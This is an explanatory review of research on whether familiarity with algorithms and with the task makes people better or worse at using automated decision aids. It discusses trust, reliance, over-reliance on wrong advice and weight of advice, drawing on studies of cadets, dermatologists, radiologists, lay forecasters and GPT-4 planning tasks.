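# Does familiarity with algorithms help or hurt people who use automated decision aids?

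## Decision aids, familiarity, trust and accuracy

A decision aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation or prediction but leaves the final decision to them. Doctors use diagnostic aids, judges use scores that estimate a defendant's risk, and personnel departments use software that screens applications. Some aids are short statistical formulas, while others use machine learning, in which a program derives rules from past examples.

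Psychologists have compared decision aids with human judgment since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and found that formulas did better than people. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) also cites a 2000 analysis of 136 studies on human health and behaviour, in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average. People who ignore a good aid therefore tend to be less accurate. But every aid makes mistakes, and people who follow all its recommendations repeat them. The evidence is mixed on whether people who know algorithms, or know the task, are better than others at deciding when to follow an aid.

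### One decision from start to finish

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a May 2025 experiment on aided decisions in which 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, identified aircraft. Before the test cases, each cadet learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail, and practised on five examples with feedback.

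A cadet sees an image of a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and identifies it. The cadet then receives a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, along with a line saying whether the adviser has been extensively tested or is still in training. The screen shows the cadet's first answer again and lets the cadet keep or change it. If the aircraft is friendly and the cadet said so, but switches to "enemy" after the adviser recommends it, the cadet has replaced a right answer with a wrong one because of the advice.

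Researchers call this arrangement, in which people answer once before the advice and again after it, a judge-advisor system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 used some version of it. The first answer is used to measure a person's unaided accuracy, meaning how often they are right without the aid. It also shows whether someone who ends up agreeing with the aid changed their answer or held the same opinion all along. In ordinary work, people often see the recommendation together with the case, so nobody can tell which happened.

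### What "familiarity" can mean

Algorithm familiarity is how well a person knows algorithms, machine learning or AI in general. Task familiarity is how well a person knows the kind of decision at hand, such as pricing cars or judging bail risk. A car dealer, for example, may know a great deal about pricing cars and nothing about algorithms.

*Decoding algorithm appreciation* (Mahmud, Islam and colleagues, 2024) measured familiarity with algorithms and familiarity with the task in 327 people who forecast the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, one month ahead. Participants rated four statements about each on a seven-point scale, including "Overall, I am familiar with algorithms" and "I know how to predict the value of the stock market index". The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.48, so people who reported one kind of familiarity tended to report the other. In a study that measures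 only one kind, the ratings may therefore partly reflect the other.

People who know nothing about algorithms in general can still know that a particular aid is usually right. Mahmud and colleagues told 177 of their participants that the algorithm had beaten professional advisers about 80% of the time. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people 15 of a model's forecasts beside the true results. People may learn much less about an aid's accuracy just by using it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot that had been accurate or inaccurate throughout the earlier conversations. With feedback after each question, the accurate chatbot persuaded people 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned whether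 their chatbot was accurate.

Studies also differ in how they measure what a person knows. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, asked people to rank their own machine-learning knowledge on a five-point scale, then tested them with 22 questions, half on machine learning and half on mathematics and logic. Kahn and colleagues measured "knowledge" with two quiz questions and "experience" with a combination of programming, use of AI applications and technical education. Their "familiarity" measure records whether a person has heard or read about AI from friends, family or the news, which is closer to exposure than to understanding. The choice of measure matters because self-ratings and test scores can differ. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), familiarity raised people's sense of understanding a fairness tool but not their tested understanding of it.

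### Trust and reliance

Stated trust is how much a person says they trust the aid, usually on a rating scale. Mahmud and colleagues used items such as "I trust algorithms to be reliable". Reliance is how closely the person's decisions follow the aid. The two are loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system correlated at 0.43 with how often they took its recommendation, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

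A person can trust an aid highly and still rely on it little, usually because they trust someone else, often themselves, as much or more. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people whether a statistical model or a human forecaster should determine their bonus. Most of those who had equal confidence in the two chose the human. Trust ratings also tend to concern algorithms in general, whereas each decision concerns a recommendation about one case, which a person may have good reason to think is mistaken.

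Raees and Papangelis point out that, conversely, a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. Someone with no idea of the answer loses little by taking doubtful advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system.

Kahn and colleagues found that cadets and a comparison group reported similar trust but relied on advice to different degrees. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61, and the comparison group, 702 young adults with some university education surveyed in 2022, averaged 0.59. Yet the cadets changed their answer after advice 14% of the time and the comparison group 23%. The cadets also got 77% of the practice cases right, against 52% for the comparison group, so they probably had fewer mistakes to correct. Part of the gap in reliance may therefore reflect skill rather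 than attitudes to AI.

### Following right advice and wrong advice

To judge whether a person uses an aid well, we need to know whether the aid was right each time they followed or rejected it, not just how often they followed it. Over-reliance is following the aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. The table gives the four possible outcomes and the rates Suresh and colleagues found when 175 adults judged pictures of animals and crowds while shown a machine-learning system's recommendation.

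| | Advice followed | Advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid right** | Correct use: 90.5% | Under-reliance: 9.5% |
| **Aid wrong** | Over-reliance: 71.3% | Correct rejection: 28.7% |

Each row adds up to 100%. The experimenters chose cases so that half of the recommendations were wrong, although the systems were right 72% to 93% of the time on these kinds of pictures. Wrong recommendations, shown in the lower row, would be less common in normal use.

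Discrimination is the ability to follow right advice more often than wrong advice. In the table, it is the difference between 90.5% and 71.3%, or about 19 percentage points. Someone who accepts all advice or rejects all of it scores zero, so discrimination does not depend on how much a person relies on the aid overall.

People tell right advice from wrong partly by using what they already know about the case, and seeing the advice can make them rely less on that knowledge. In the crowd task, participants chose which of two photographs showed more people. Those who did not see the recommendation matched it 72.3% of the time when it was right and 28.6% of the time when it was wrong, a difference of almost 44 points. When the recommendation was visible, the rates were 90.4% and 64.6%, a difference of about 26 points. Seeing the recommendation increased agreement in both cases, but much more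 when it was wrong, because participants had more correct answers of their own to change.

Changing an aid's design can likewise make people rely on it more without helping them tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice improved participants' overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

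Studies define over-reliance somewhat differently. Raees and Papangelis describe an older convention that counts every wrong final answer given after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. A newer convention, from 2023, leaves out cases where the person's first answer agreed with the advice, because one can't tell from these cases whether the person could distinguish good advice from bad. The same decisions can therefore produce different rates of over-reliance.

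### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then measure reliance by the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had 202 people guess a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, and the true weight was 164. If a participant first guesses 143 pounds and then moves to 152, the weight of advice is (152 − 143) ÷ (163 − 143) = 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45. Ignoring the advice gives 0, and adopting it fully gives 1. Values fall outside that range when people move away from the advice or overshoot it, and Logg and colleagues reset these to 0 or 1.

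Weight of advice measures how much participants rely on an aid, not whether that reliance is warranted. In this example, the error falls from 21 pounds to 12, and relying more on the advice would have reduced it further, but only because the advice was good. If the true weight had been 140 pounds, the same move would have increased the error from 3 pounds to 12, and the weight of advice would still be 0.45.

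### Aversion and appreciation

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The model outperformed the human forecasters in all their studies. Participants who had not seen the model perform mostly chose it, although later writers have often taken the finding as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms.

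Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. In Logg and colleagues' photograph experiment, the average weight of advice was 0.45 when participants were told the 163-pound estimate came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they were told it came from other people. Mahmud and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any reliance on an algorithm's advice.

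### The puzzle

Familiarity may be associated with more trust and less accuracy. Mahmud and colleagues found that people who rated themselves more familiar with algorithms also reported more trust in them, and that people with more trust gave the advice more weight. Task familiarity had no clear link with trust. The study did not measure accuracy, so it could not show whether the familiar participants forecast better or worse. The "algorithm" was actually the average forecast of six human experts. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, cite an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues in which explanations of an AI system's advice led people who reported higher task familiarity to over-rely on that advice (automation bias).

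*Engaging with AI* (2025) studied decisions about managing diabetes. In one condition, people who called themselves familiar with the subject were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 69.4% for unfamiliar people. One group had 10 people and the other had 8, so the difference could easily be chance, but the result gives no hint that familiarity did harm.

According to the misplaced-trust explanation, users who are familiar with algorithms do worse because they trust the aid more than it deserves. This is a claim of mediation, meaning that familiarity affects accuracy through trust. It requires separate evidence that familiarity raises trust and that trust lowers accuracy. The second link is less obvious, because people who rely more on an aid that is better than they are should make better decisions, unless the extra reliance comes mainly when the aid is wrong.

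There are four competing views of how familiarity with algorithms affects performance. The first is the misplaced-trust explanation, that people who feel comfortable with algorithms follow them too readily. The second is that real knowledge protects people from bad advice, perhaps only once they have enough of it, since Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found that the tendency to switch to an AI's answer does not change linearly with knowledge, experience and familiarity. The third is that experienced people trust the aid too little. In Logg and colleagues' study, professional forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did and lost accuracy as a result. The fourth is that self-rated familiarity does not measure knowledge, so a link between high ratings and poor decisions would be weak evidence of how knowing about algorithms affects judgment.

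## The view that familiar users trust the aid too much

The misplaced-trust explanation is a chain with three links: familiarity raises trust, trust raises reliance, and reliance carries the aid's errors into the decision.

A loan officer might have used chatbots and recommendation systems for years and mostly found them helpful. When her bank installs software that predicts which borrowers will default, she has no record of its accuracy, so she judges it by the systems she knows. If it flags an application that looks sound to her, she assumes it has detected a problem she missed and rejects the application. A colleague who finds algorithms strange would read the file again and approve the loan. She will probably never find out whether she made a mistake, because the bank does not learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

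The explanation holds only if a familiar user's trust comes from something other than this aid's own record, since trust based on a good record would be deserved. Her extra reliance must also include cases that she would have decided correctly alone, because bad advice does no harm when she would have made the same mistake without it.

No single study appears to show the whole pattern, in which people who call themselves familiar with algorithms and with the task report more trust and then decide less accurately. Mahmud and colleagues (2024) provide most of the evidence that familiarity raises trust and much of the evidence that trust raises reliance. Suresh and colleagues (2020) provide most of the evidence that reliance leads people to adopt the aid's errors. *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) and *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics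 in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) connect familiarity with reliance. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the whole pattern. The table shows what each study measured.

| Study | Algorithm familiarity | Task familiarity | Stated trust | Reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | Tested | No | No | Yes | Yes |
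| Mahmud and colleagues | Self-rated | Self-rated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gill and colleagues | Self-rated | Self-rated | No | Yes | Game scores |
| Colombatto and colleagues | Frequency of use | Self-rated skill | Confidence in the AI | Yes | Quality of plans |
| Spillner and colleagues | Any past use of AI | Self-rated | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The nearest thing to a single test

Spillner and colleagues asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office. Each person saw the records of 15 second-year students, including their grades, exams passed, family background and debts, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. Every record came with an AI prediction, which the researchers had set in advance so that 4 of the 15 were wrong. Afterwards, participants filled in a trust questionnaire, rated whether they had the knowledge the task required, and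 said whether they had used AI before.

People who rated their knowledge of the task more highly also trusted the AI more, but they did not accept its wrong predictions measurably more often. Past experience with AI made no measurable difference to trust or over-reliance.

These results are weak evidence against the chain. Each participant saw only four wrong predictions, and a yes-or-no question about past use is a crude measure of familiarity, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

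Spillner and colleagues propose another reason why people who know a task might trust an aid. Participants who found the records easy to judge may have thought better of the AI because they saw it reach the same conclusions they had. The link between knowledge and trust was stronger among people who had to give their own answer before seeing the prediction, which fits this explanation. Trust of this kind does little harm, because it comes from cases in which the person and the aid already agree.

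### From familiarity to trust

Mahmud and colleagues give two reasons why familiarity with algorithms should raise trust. People who understand roughly how algorithms work no longer see their workings as hidden, and people who have dealt with algorithms before feel less uncertain about what the next one will do. Both could raise trust even if the next algorithm is inaccurate.

In their stock-index experiment, a difference of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) in algorithm familiarity was associated with a difference of 0.24 standard deviations in trust. Familiarity was therefore one of many influences on trust. The full model, which also included task familiarity and what participants knew about the algorithm's performance, explained about 16% of the variation in trust.

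The link was stronger among participants who had read that the algorithm usually beat professional advisers. This fits poorly with the misplaced-trust explanation, because it is reasonable to trust an algorithm more after hearing that it performs well. The performance claim was part of the experiment's cover story, but participants had no way of knowing that. The familiar participants may have better understood what the claim meant.

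The order of events also leaves room for doubt, because participants made their forecasts before they answered the questions about familiarity and trust. Someone who had just adopted the algorithm's forecast might have called algorithms trustworthy to be consistent. In that case, reliance would have raised stated trust, rather than trust raising reliance as the chain requires.

Colombatto and colleagues provide better evidence of cause, but they studied brief exposure to one system, not long familiarity. In their second experiment, 300 people wrote plans for events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. The researchers randomly chose who would see a plan written by OpenAI's language model GPT-4. People who saw the plans became more confident in the AI's information than people who worked alone, even though the researchers had secretly removed three important steps from each plan. Seeing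 fluent output was enough to raise trust, without any evidence that the output was complete. But when participants later planned another event without help, those who had seen the AI's plans were no more confident in it than the others.

Mahmud and colleagues welcome the link between familiarity and trust, and advise organisations to teach employees about algorithms so that they will trust and use them more. If the misplaced-trust explanation is right, such training would also lead employees to accept more of the algorithms' mistakes, unless it taught them when to expect mistakes.

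Findings on how task familiarity relates to trust are mixed. Mahmud and colleagues found no clear link, Spillner and colleagues found a positive one, and studies of clinicians tend to find a negative one. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, published in May 2025, compared qualified radiographers with students. The radiographers trusted the AI less, and wrong feedback reduced their accuracy by 4.3%, compared with 9.6% for the students.

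The studies probably disagree partly because "familiar" means something different in each. A member of the public who feels able to judge a student's record is relying on everyday knowledge. A radiographer has years of practice and a professional reputation to protect, and has probably seen cases that a machine would have got wrong. There is some evidence that lay people who feel familiar with a task trust the aid too much, but very little that experienced professionals do.

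### From trust to reliance

People who trust an aid more follow it somewhat more. In the experiment by Mahmud and colleagues, participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher had a weight of advice about 0.33 standard deviations higher. The researchers found no measurable link between algorithm familiarity and the weight of advice once they controlled for trust. They conclude that trust fully mediates the effect of familiarity, as the first half of the misplaced-trust explanation predicts.

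The combined effect is small. Multiplying the two links gives 0.24 × 0.33, or about 0.08 standard deviations. The standard deviation of the weight of advice was 0.385, so on this estimate a person one standard deviation more familiar with algorithms would give the advice about 0.03 more weight, moving about 48% of the way to the algorithm's forecast instead of the average 45%. If the advice were wrong by 100 index points and the person's own first estimate were exactly right, the extra familiarity would add about 3 points of error.

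In a follow-up analysis, Mahmud and colleagues found that familiarity with the task had a different effect. People who knew more about forecasting share prices gave the advice less weight, although they did not trust algorithms any less. They may have been more confident in their own forecasts.

Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between stated trust and how often people's answers agreed with the AI, so trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. The correlation was the same when they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer and the person switched.

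The link also appears among professionals. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether skin lesions in images were benign or malignant, before and after seeing AI advice. Doctors who were more inclined to trust technology in general trusted this system more and relied on it more. Doctors with more medical experience relied on it less.

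Most of these doctors hardly used the advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected it in 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they changed it to a wrong one in 82 of 569 cases. Average accuracy rose by about 1%. The AI's errors did affect some decisions, but the doctors lost more accuracy by ignoring good advice.

Trust may matter most because it affects whether people check an answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Some people checked every time and others never did. Checking depended mainly on attitudes they already held, such as trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself.

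This supports the account of the loan officer who does not reopen the file. A person who decides in advance whether to check cannot reserve checking for doubtful answers. But checking did not reliably help, since people who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate and people who searched the web did not. Yazan and colleagues also found that people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity led to misplaced trust.

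### Rock, paper, scissors

Gill and colleagues studied reliance in rock-paper-scissors, where each choice had an immediate result. Nobody can gain an advantage over an opponent who plays at random, but most people fall into patterns, such as repeating a move that has just won. The researchers trained an algorithm to find such patterns over about 10,000 rounds. When it played 50 rounds against each participant, it beat about 60% of them.

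In the main part of the experiment, 88 students and other participants played 50 rounds with the algorithm's advice against people who had no help. They chose a move, saw the recommended move, and then kept their choice or switched. They had 12 seconds to choose and earned money for wins and draws in randomly selected rounds.

People who were more familiar with algorithms or strategy games relied more on the aid. Each additional point on a 0-to-5 scale of algorithm familiarity lowered the odds of rejecting the advice by about 30%. Experience with online strategy games also lowered those odds, as did a high opinion of one's own skill at strategy games. This last result is surprising, because people who think they play well might be expected to prefer their own moves.

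Relying on the advice improved players' results. Had participants always taken it, they would have won 35.2% of rounds instead of 30.8%, and lost 30.6% instead of 35.3%. With two points for a win and one for a draw, that would raise the score over 50 rounds from about 48 points to about 52. The half of players who rejected advice less often did better than their opponents, while the other half did worse. Gill and colleagues compared players by rejection rate, so it is an inference that the familiar players also scored higher, but nothing in the results suggests that familiarity lowered their scores. The main problem was again too little reliance, as players rejected the advice half the time when it contradicted their first choice.

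In another part of the experiment, the participants kept their adviser but played against a copy of it. Neither algorithm familiarity nor gaming experience had a measurable link with reliance here, even though twice as many people received advice. Players also rejected more advice overall, 44% compared with 35%. Gill and colleagues suggest that an adviser no stronger than the opponent gives players an even contest rather than an advantage. If familiarity made people generally more willing to follow algorithms, the familiar players should have followed this advice more too. Their reliance seems to have depended on whether the advice could help them.

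The way the researchers measured familiarity also weakens the result as evidence for the chain. The scale averaged four items: how helpful people found recommendations in online shops, how helpful they found them on streaming services, how strong they thought computer programs were at games such as chess and poker, and how well they could program. Only the last item is plainly about knowledge, while the others largely measure a good opinion of algorithms, so people who scored high on them would be expected to take more advice. Participants also answered these questions after the game, when they had already seen how useful the advice was.

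### Frequent users of generative AI

In the first experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, run in early 2024, 200 people representative of the US population by age and sex planned four events each. For each event, they could use a question written by the researchers to ask GPT-4 for a plan. The researchers measured reliance by how closely the wording of a participant's final plan resembled the AI's.

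People who used generative AI more often in daily life relied more on the AI's plans, but the correlation was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in reliance. Frequent users were no more likely to ask for a plan, perhaps because nearly everybody asked. Participants requested help for 81% of the events. More than half of the plans written with help were at least 80% similar to the AI's text, so copying was common among both frequent and occasional users.

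Before each event, participants had also rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves. Those with more confidence in the AI asked for its plan more often and copied more of it, while those with more confidence in themselves did both less. So someone familiar with both algorithms and the task may have more of both kinds of confidence, and their effects on reliance would then partly cancel out.

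The researchers had removed one important step from each AI plan to see whether people would notice. Participants who took the AI's plan included the missing step 15% of the time, compared with 30% for those who planned alone. In the second experiment, which randomly assigned people to see the AI's plans or not, those who saw them included 18% of the missing steps and those who did not included 25%. The random assignment shows that the advice itself caused some of the omissions, rather than attracting people who would have forgotten the steps anyway.

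Yet the plans written with help were better overall. They covered 55% of the steps in a model answer in both experiments, compared with 27% for people who declined help in the first and 44% for people who had none in the second. GPT-4 both wrote the advice and scored the plans, so the scores may have favoured plans that resembled its own. Even so, the results show that an aid can lead users to miss the steps it omits while improving most of their work. The researchers compared frequency of use only with requests for help and reliance on it, so the experiments do not show whether frequent users missed more steps than other people.

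*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) contradicts the idea that experience with AI leads people to accept its errors. It reports how often people abandoned a correct first answer because the AI disagreed: 32.3% of the time for those with previous experience of AI and 40.2% for those without. Experienced people also switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one less often, 47.1% of the time against 51.0%. Experience went with less reliance in both situations, but the difference was larger when the AI was wrong.

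### What wrong advice does to accuracy

Suresh and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of what happens when people follow wrong advice. They recruited 175 adults through public mailing lists, Reddit and Facebook groups. Participants took the 22-question knowledge test and then judged 32 cases. In half the cases they compared the sizes of two crowds, and in the other half they had to tell apart animals that look alike, such as leopards and jaguars or beavers and marmots. They saw three solved examples before each set of four cases.

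Every participant worked under four treatments:

- no recommendation
- a recommendation from a real machine-learning system
- a recommendation with four short videos about the system, which participants could watch or skip
- a recommendation with the same videos, which participants had to watch

Each treatment covered four cases in each task, and the system's recommendation was right in two and wrong in two. The researchers knew what the system would have recommended even when participants saw no recommendation, so they could compare accuracy with and without advice on both kinds of case.

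Unaided accuracy was 58.7% for animals and 71.9% for crowds, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows how advice changed it.

| Task | Recommendation | Right without seeing it | Right after seeing it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Right | 59.4% | 90.7% | +31.3 |
| Animals | Wrong | 58.0% | 21.9% | −36.1 |
| Crowds | Right | 72.3% | 90.4% | +18.1 |
| Crowds | Wrong | 71.4% | 35.4% | −36.0 |

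Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 36 points in both tasks, even though people were much better at judging crowds than animals. Being better at a task left people with less to gain from right advice, but it did not reduce the harm from wrong advice. Overall accuracy also fell, though that depended on the experimenters making half of the advice wrong.

Some of the wrong recommendations came with warning signs, such as a dark or blurred photograph, or very low and nearly equal probabilities for the two animals. Participants rejected these recommendations more often than wrong ones that looked normal (28% against 15% for animals, and 41% against 30% for crowds), but most people still followed them.

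The videos, each 15 to 45 seconds long, explained how the system worked, what data its developers had trained it on, how accurate it was on similar pictures and what it had calculated in the case at hand. Agreement with the recommendations rose, although this information might be expected to make people more careful. Compared with the recommendation alone, compulsory videos raised agreement by 8 points in the crowd task and by 3.7 points in the animal task, though the smaller rise could have been chance. Participants who had watched a video were also more likely to follow wrong recommendations that looked normal. Their agreement did not depend on whether the performance video reported high or low accuracy.

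The videos made people a little more familiar with the system, and people then followed it more without becoming more accurate when it was wrong. This may be the study's most useful result for the misplaced-trust explanation. But a few minutes of video are a poor substitute for years of experience, and the effect may come more from the impression that the developers had been thorough than from familiarity.

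*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, published in November 2026, reports an experiment that found a similar pattern with a more accurate AI aid, which was right in 75% of cases. Participants who saw a richer display of its advice followed right advice 77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% for a plainer display. They also followed wrong advice more often (64.6% compared with 56.2%), but with this aid the gains outweighed the losses.

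The loss from wrong advice can be even larger among professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

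This nearly fits the misplaced-trust explanation, in which people learn to trust an aid and then accept its errors. But the trust came from the aid's apparently perfect record, and long familiarity with the task reduced the damage. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) likewise found that after a wrong AI label, tutors gave wrong answers less often than lay participants (66.0% versus 75.5%).

### The participants who knew most

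In the study by Suresh and colleagues, the participants with the best test scores were among the least harmed by wrong advice. They should have been harmed most if knowing about algorithms made people trust them too much. The researchers sorted participants into five groups by test score because self-ratings had proved unreliable. When the recommendation was wrong, the group with high scores in both machine learning and mathematics was more accurate than every other group except the one with high scores in mathematics and medium scores in machine learning.

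The groups had been about equally accurate without advice, so the top group's advantage did not come from being better at judging animals or crowds. Its members still followed some wrong advice, and their accuracy clearly fell when they had to watch the videos. Under the other two treatments with recommendations, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. But the group had only 19 people, so a moderate loss could have gone undetected.

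Skill in mathematics seemed to protect them from wrong advice more than knowledge of machine learning did. Among people with similar mathematics scores, those with medium machine-learning scores handled wrong advice no better or worse than those with low scores. Among people with medium machine-learning scores who had to watch the videos, those who were good at mathematics resisted wrong advice better than those who were not.

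The videos that showed the system's calculations may help to explain why. After watching them, people in the higher-scoring groups tended to reject more of the wrong recommendations that came with warning signs, while people in the lower-scoring groups tended to accept more of them. Most of these differences could have been due to chance, but they suggest that some viewers learned from a video that the recommendation was uncertain, while others who watched the same video only got the impression that the system was sophisticated.

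Suresh and colleagues did not test every step of the misplaced-trust explanation. They use "trust" to mean agreement with a recommendation, and did not ask participants how much they trusted the system. They also did not measure task familiarity, so the same group could have included a zoologist and someone who had never seen a marmot. And because they sorted people by test score, someone who felt familiar with algorithms but knew little about them would have counted as having low knowledge. The misplaced-trust explanation could still be true of such people.

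## The view that real knowledge protects users from bad advice

In the study by Suresh and colleagues, the people who knew the most were among the least harmed by wrong recommendations. This fits a second view, that familiarity helps when it consists of real knowledge, because a knowledgeable user can tell which recommendations to reject.

Knowing how algorithms fail could protect users from bad advice, and so could knowing enough about the subject to judge a case without the algorithm. Suppose a bank's software predicts that a beekeeper will default on a loan. One loan officer knows that such software learns from past loans and that the bank has hardly ever lent to beekeepers, so she doubts the prediction even though she knows nothing about bees. Her colleague has never thought about how the software works, but he has lent to farmers for 20 years and can see from the accounts that the business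 is sound. Either officer can reject this prediction and still accept the next one.

*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) gives a similar account of students who write with chatbots, in which those who know more about AI use it no less than others but put more effort into checking its output. This idea comes from earlier theory, not from the study's results.

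Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to recognise wrong advice and act accordingly. If knowledge protects people in this sense, it should reduce their acceptance of wrong advice more than of right advice.

### A little knowledge and a lot

Knowledge may protect people only once they have enough of it. Horowitz and Kahn develop this idea in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (released in 2023, published in a journal in 2024). They expect people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it. People who know a little have mostly seen it succeed, so they think they understand it and follow it too readily. People who know a lot have also seen it fail. After a week with a chatbot, for example, a user may know only that it writes good summaries. After a year, they have probably seen it cite an article that does not exist, so they check its references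 but still trust its spelling.

If this view is right, people should rely more on decision aids when they know a little about algorithms, and less as they learn more. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their ability.

They tested the idea on about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only urban adults. Participants did an aircraft-identification task like the one the West Point cadets did in 2025, with five practice cases and ten test cases. In each test case, they were randomly assigned advice from an AI algorithm, a human analyst or nobody, and the advice was randomly right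 or wrong. Participants found the task hard, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would give 2.5.

Horowitz and Kahn combined three measures into an index of background in AI:

background = (1/5 × knowledge) + (2/5 × familiarity) + (2/5 × experience)

The measures resemble those in the West Point study, so familiarity again means having heard or read about AI. The index gives the least weight to knowledge, the score on two quiz questions, because the questions were so hard that only 25 of 9,016 people got both entirely right. If each measure runs from 0 to 1, someone with a perfect quiz score and no other exposure to AI scores 0.2, which is below the average of 0.23, while someone with no correct answers could score 0.8. The index therefore mainly reflects exposure, and most of it is self-reported. This matters because self-rated and tested AI literacy were almost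 unrelated (a correlation of 0.055) in the three comparisons that *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) combined.

The table gives the researchers' estimates of how often people switched their answer after AI advice.

| Measure | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

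All four curves rise and then fall, as the theory predicts, but the fall is less certain than it appears in the table. The fitted equation for the combined index contains the terms 1.289 × background and −1.547 × background², so the curve peaks at 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31, so according to the equation, more background went with more switching for most people.

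The final figure of 16% appears to be the equation's prediction for an index score of 1, which nobody reached. The same equation gives about 19% at 0.86, the highest score in the summary statistics, so the people with the most background would switch about as often as those with none.

The equation can also suggest a fall where there is none. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, warns that a statistically significant squared term does not establish a U-shaped relation, or an upside-down one. A relation that rises steeply and then flattens can also produce a significant squared term, because a curve fits it better than a straight line. The later journal article, *Two Lines*, reports that in some scenarios the usual method always finds a U shape where none exists. It recommends fitting one straight line to the low values and another to the high values, then checking whether they slope in opposite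 directions.

Horowitz and Kahn relied on the squared term, but they also plotted the average rate of switching at each level of the index. These averages, which do not depend on the equation, also rose, peaked near the average index score and fell above about 0.31. Switching probably does decline at higher index scores, but the size of the decline and the point where it starts are unclear.

A decline in switching would not by itself show that knowledge helps users, because the measure combines responses to right and wrong advice. Suppose half the advice is right. One person switches after 24% of right recommendations and 8% of wrong ones, while another switches after 16% of each. Both switch in 16% of cases overall, so they would appear at the same point on the curve, even though only the first can tell good advice from bad.

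In an additional analysis that addresses the question more directly, Horowitz and Kahn calculated how often switching to the adviser's answer corrected a mistake instead of creating one. If people were guessing, about half of these switches should be corrections. Among people who got no more than two practice cases right, the share of corrections rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. The researchers describe the gain in accuracy as especially marked in this group.

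This is the study's best evidence that knowledge protects people. It suggests that knowing about AI helps most when a person cannot judge the case alone. But the calculation leaves out everyone who kept their first answer, so it does not show whether people with more background in AI also rejected more good advice.

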